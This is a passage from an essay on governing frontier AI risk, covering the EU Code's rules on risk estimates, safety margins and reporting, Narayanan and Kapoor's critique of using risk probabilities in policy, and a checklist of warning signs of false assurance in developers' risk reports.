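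Developers who sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, a position in a table, or a word such as "moderate". They must use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define this term.

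The Code sets no numerical limit on risk. Developers choose their own criteria, which for the main risks must include measurable levels of AI capability and may include risk estimates. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that they have to set these criteria in advance, so they can't relax them when deciding on a release.

When developers apply these criteria, they must include a safety margin that allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

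- the sources of risk, for example if capabilities improve after the assessment
- the assessment itself, for example if evaluators didn't bring out all of the AI's abilities, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past
- the safeguards, for example if people get around them or switch them off

This covers much of the reporting sheet, including the expiry date and the attackers. The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because it gives the EU's AI Office a reason to ask about cases like the early reactor and Shuttle estimates. The examples don't include unlisted pathways, though these clearly limit an assessment.

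The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be, beyond "appropriate". In an example framework, METR (2025) bases margins on the level of uncertainty. That is the right principle, but it leaves the developer to judge that level. The developer in the invented example could claim a tenfold margin by citing the first range, but would have no margin if the AI Office asked for the range across structures.

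Developers must decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, because small risks add up. If ten risks each have an upper bound of a fifth of the limit, the total could be twice the limit.

The reporting requirement may be the most useful one for a reviewer. Before releasing an AI, developers must send the AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the margins they used and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a probability bound, those conditions are its structural assumptions. A developer who listed them all would have completed most of the sheet.

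### Should policy use these numbers at all?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against basing policy on these estimates. They say there are three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to use past cases, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third is to trust the forecaster's judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the 75th percentile estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among superforecasters.

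A forecaster's good track record doesn't tell us much about their accuracy on rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take around 100 million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and around a trillion with another. A bound of one in 10,000 is far below the level where anyone could detect that kind of error.

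They also argue on political grounds that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a number with no solid basis makes such a belief look like a finding. They suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to work on AI risk or take up forecasting. They don't object to forecasts as research or to companies using them, and they accept that better evidence could change their view.

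A regulator has to decide whether to approve an AI system even if nobody writes down a probability. Either decision implies a judgement about whether the risk is acceptable, and outsiders can't examine that judgement if the probability is left unwritten. They can examine a specific claim, such as that capable actors will make less than one attempt every two years, and incident records could prove it wrong.

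Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied under their essay that uncertainty is a problem for their position too, asking how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk when the probabilities are so unreliable, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk is high.

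Having to decide doesn't make a number reliable, however, and a regulator can act without one. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommended reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, neither of which requires a probability of catastrophe. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (December 2025) defends risk modelling, arguing that scenarios without estimates can't support decisions about trade-offs. But it also argues against governments relying on probabilities alone, and finds that all five sectors it reviewed, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, also use fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimated probability. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues warned that without standard methods, regulators are left with qualitative descriptions and competing approaches.

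The two sides disagree less about probability bounds than about headline estimates of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to clearly explain its method and evidence, and a completed reporting sheet would do that. They also observe that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, and this limit applies to the reserve.

Their argument is stronger against a low upper bound than against the high estimates they had in mind. They place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, and set aside the possibility that estimates are too low. But a developer who cites a bound of one in 100,000 to win approval is asking the public to accept a risk, so the developer also has to justify the number. That is very hard to do without past cases, theory or meaningful track records. The reply does succeed for a more modest use, which is to find out what a regulator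 would have to believe to approve the AI system.

### Signs of false assurance

Some problems are visible in a finished report, even to a reader who can't check the calculations.

- The summary gives a bound with no conditions, or calls it "the risk" when it covers only some pathways.
- The authors describe something they didn't estimate as small or unlikely.
- The bound fell between drafts because the analysts changed an assumption, and they cite no new evidence for the change.
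- The developer chose the limit, or the list of pathways, after seeing the first results.
- All the alternative structures give nearly the same answer, and the people who proposed them all work for the developer.
- The bound is far too low for anyone to test, and there is no reserve.
- A new safeguard blocks one method of attack, and the authors reduce the total risk by the same percentage.
- The authors add cautious estimates for some pathways to best guesses for others and report only the total. Drouin and colleagues ask for separate results as well, because one very cautious estimate can hide the other contributions.
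- The report doesn't say what evidence would have led the authors to conclude that the AI system exceeds the limit.

None of these proves the bound is wrong, but a regulator who finds one should ask for the missing row of the reporting sheet before comparing the bound with a limit.
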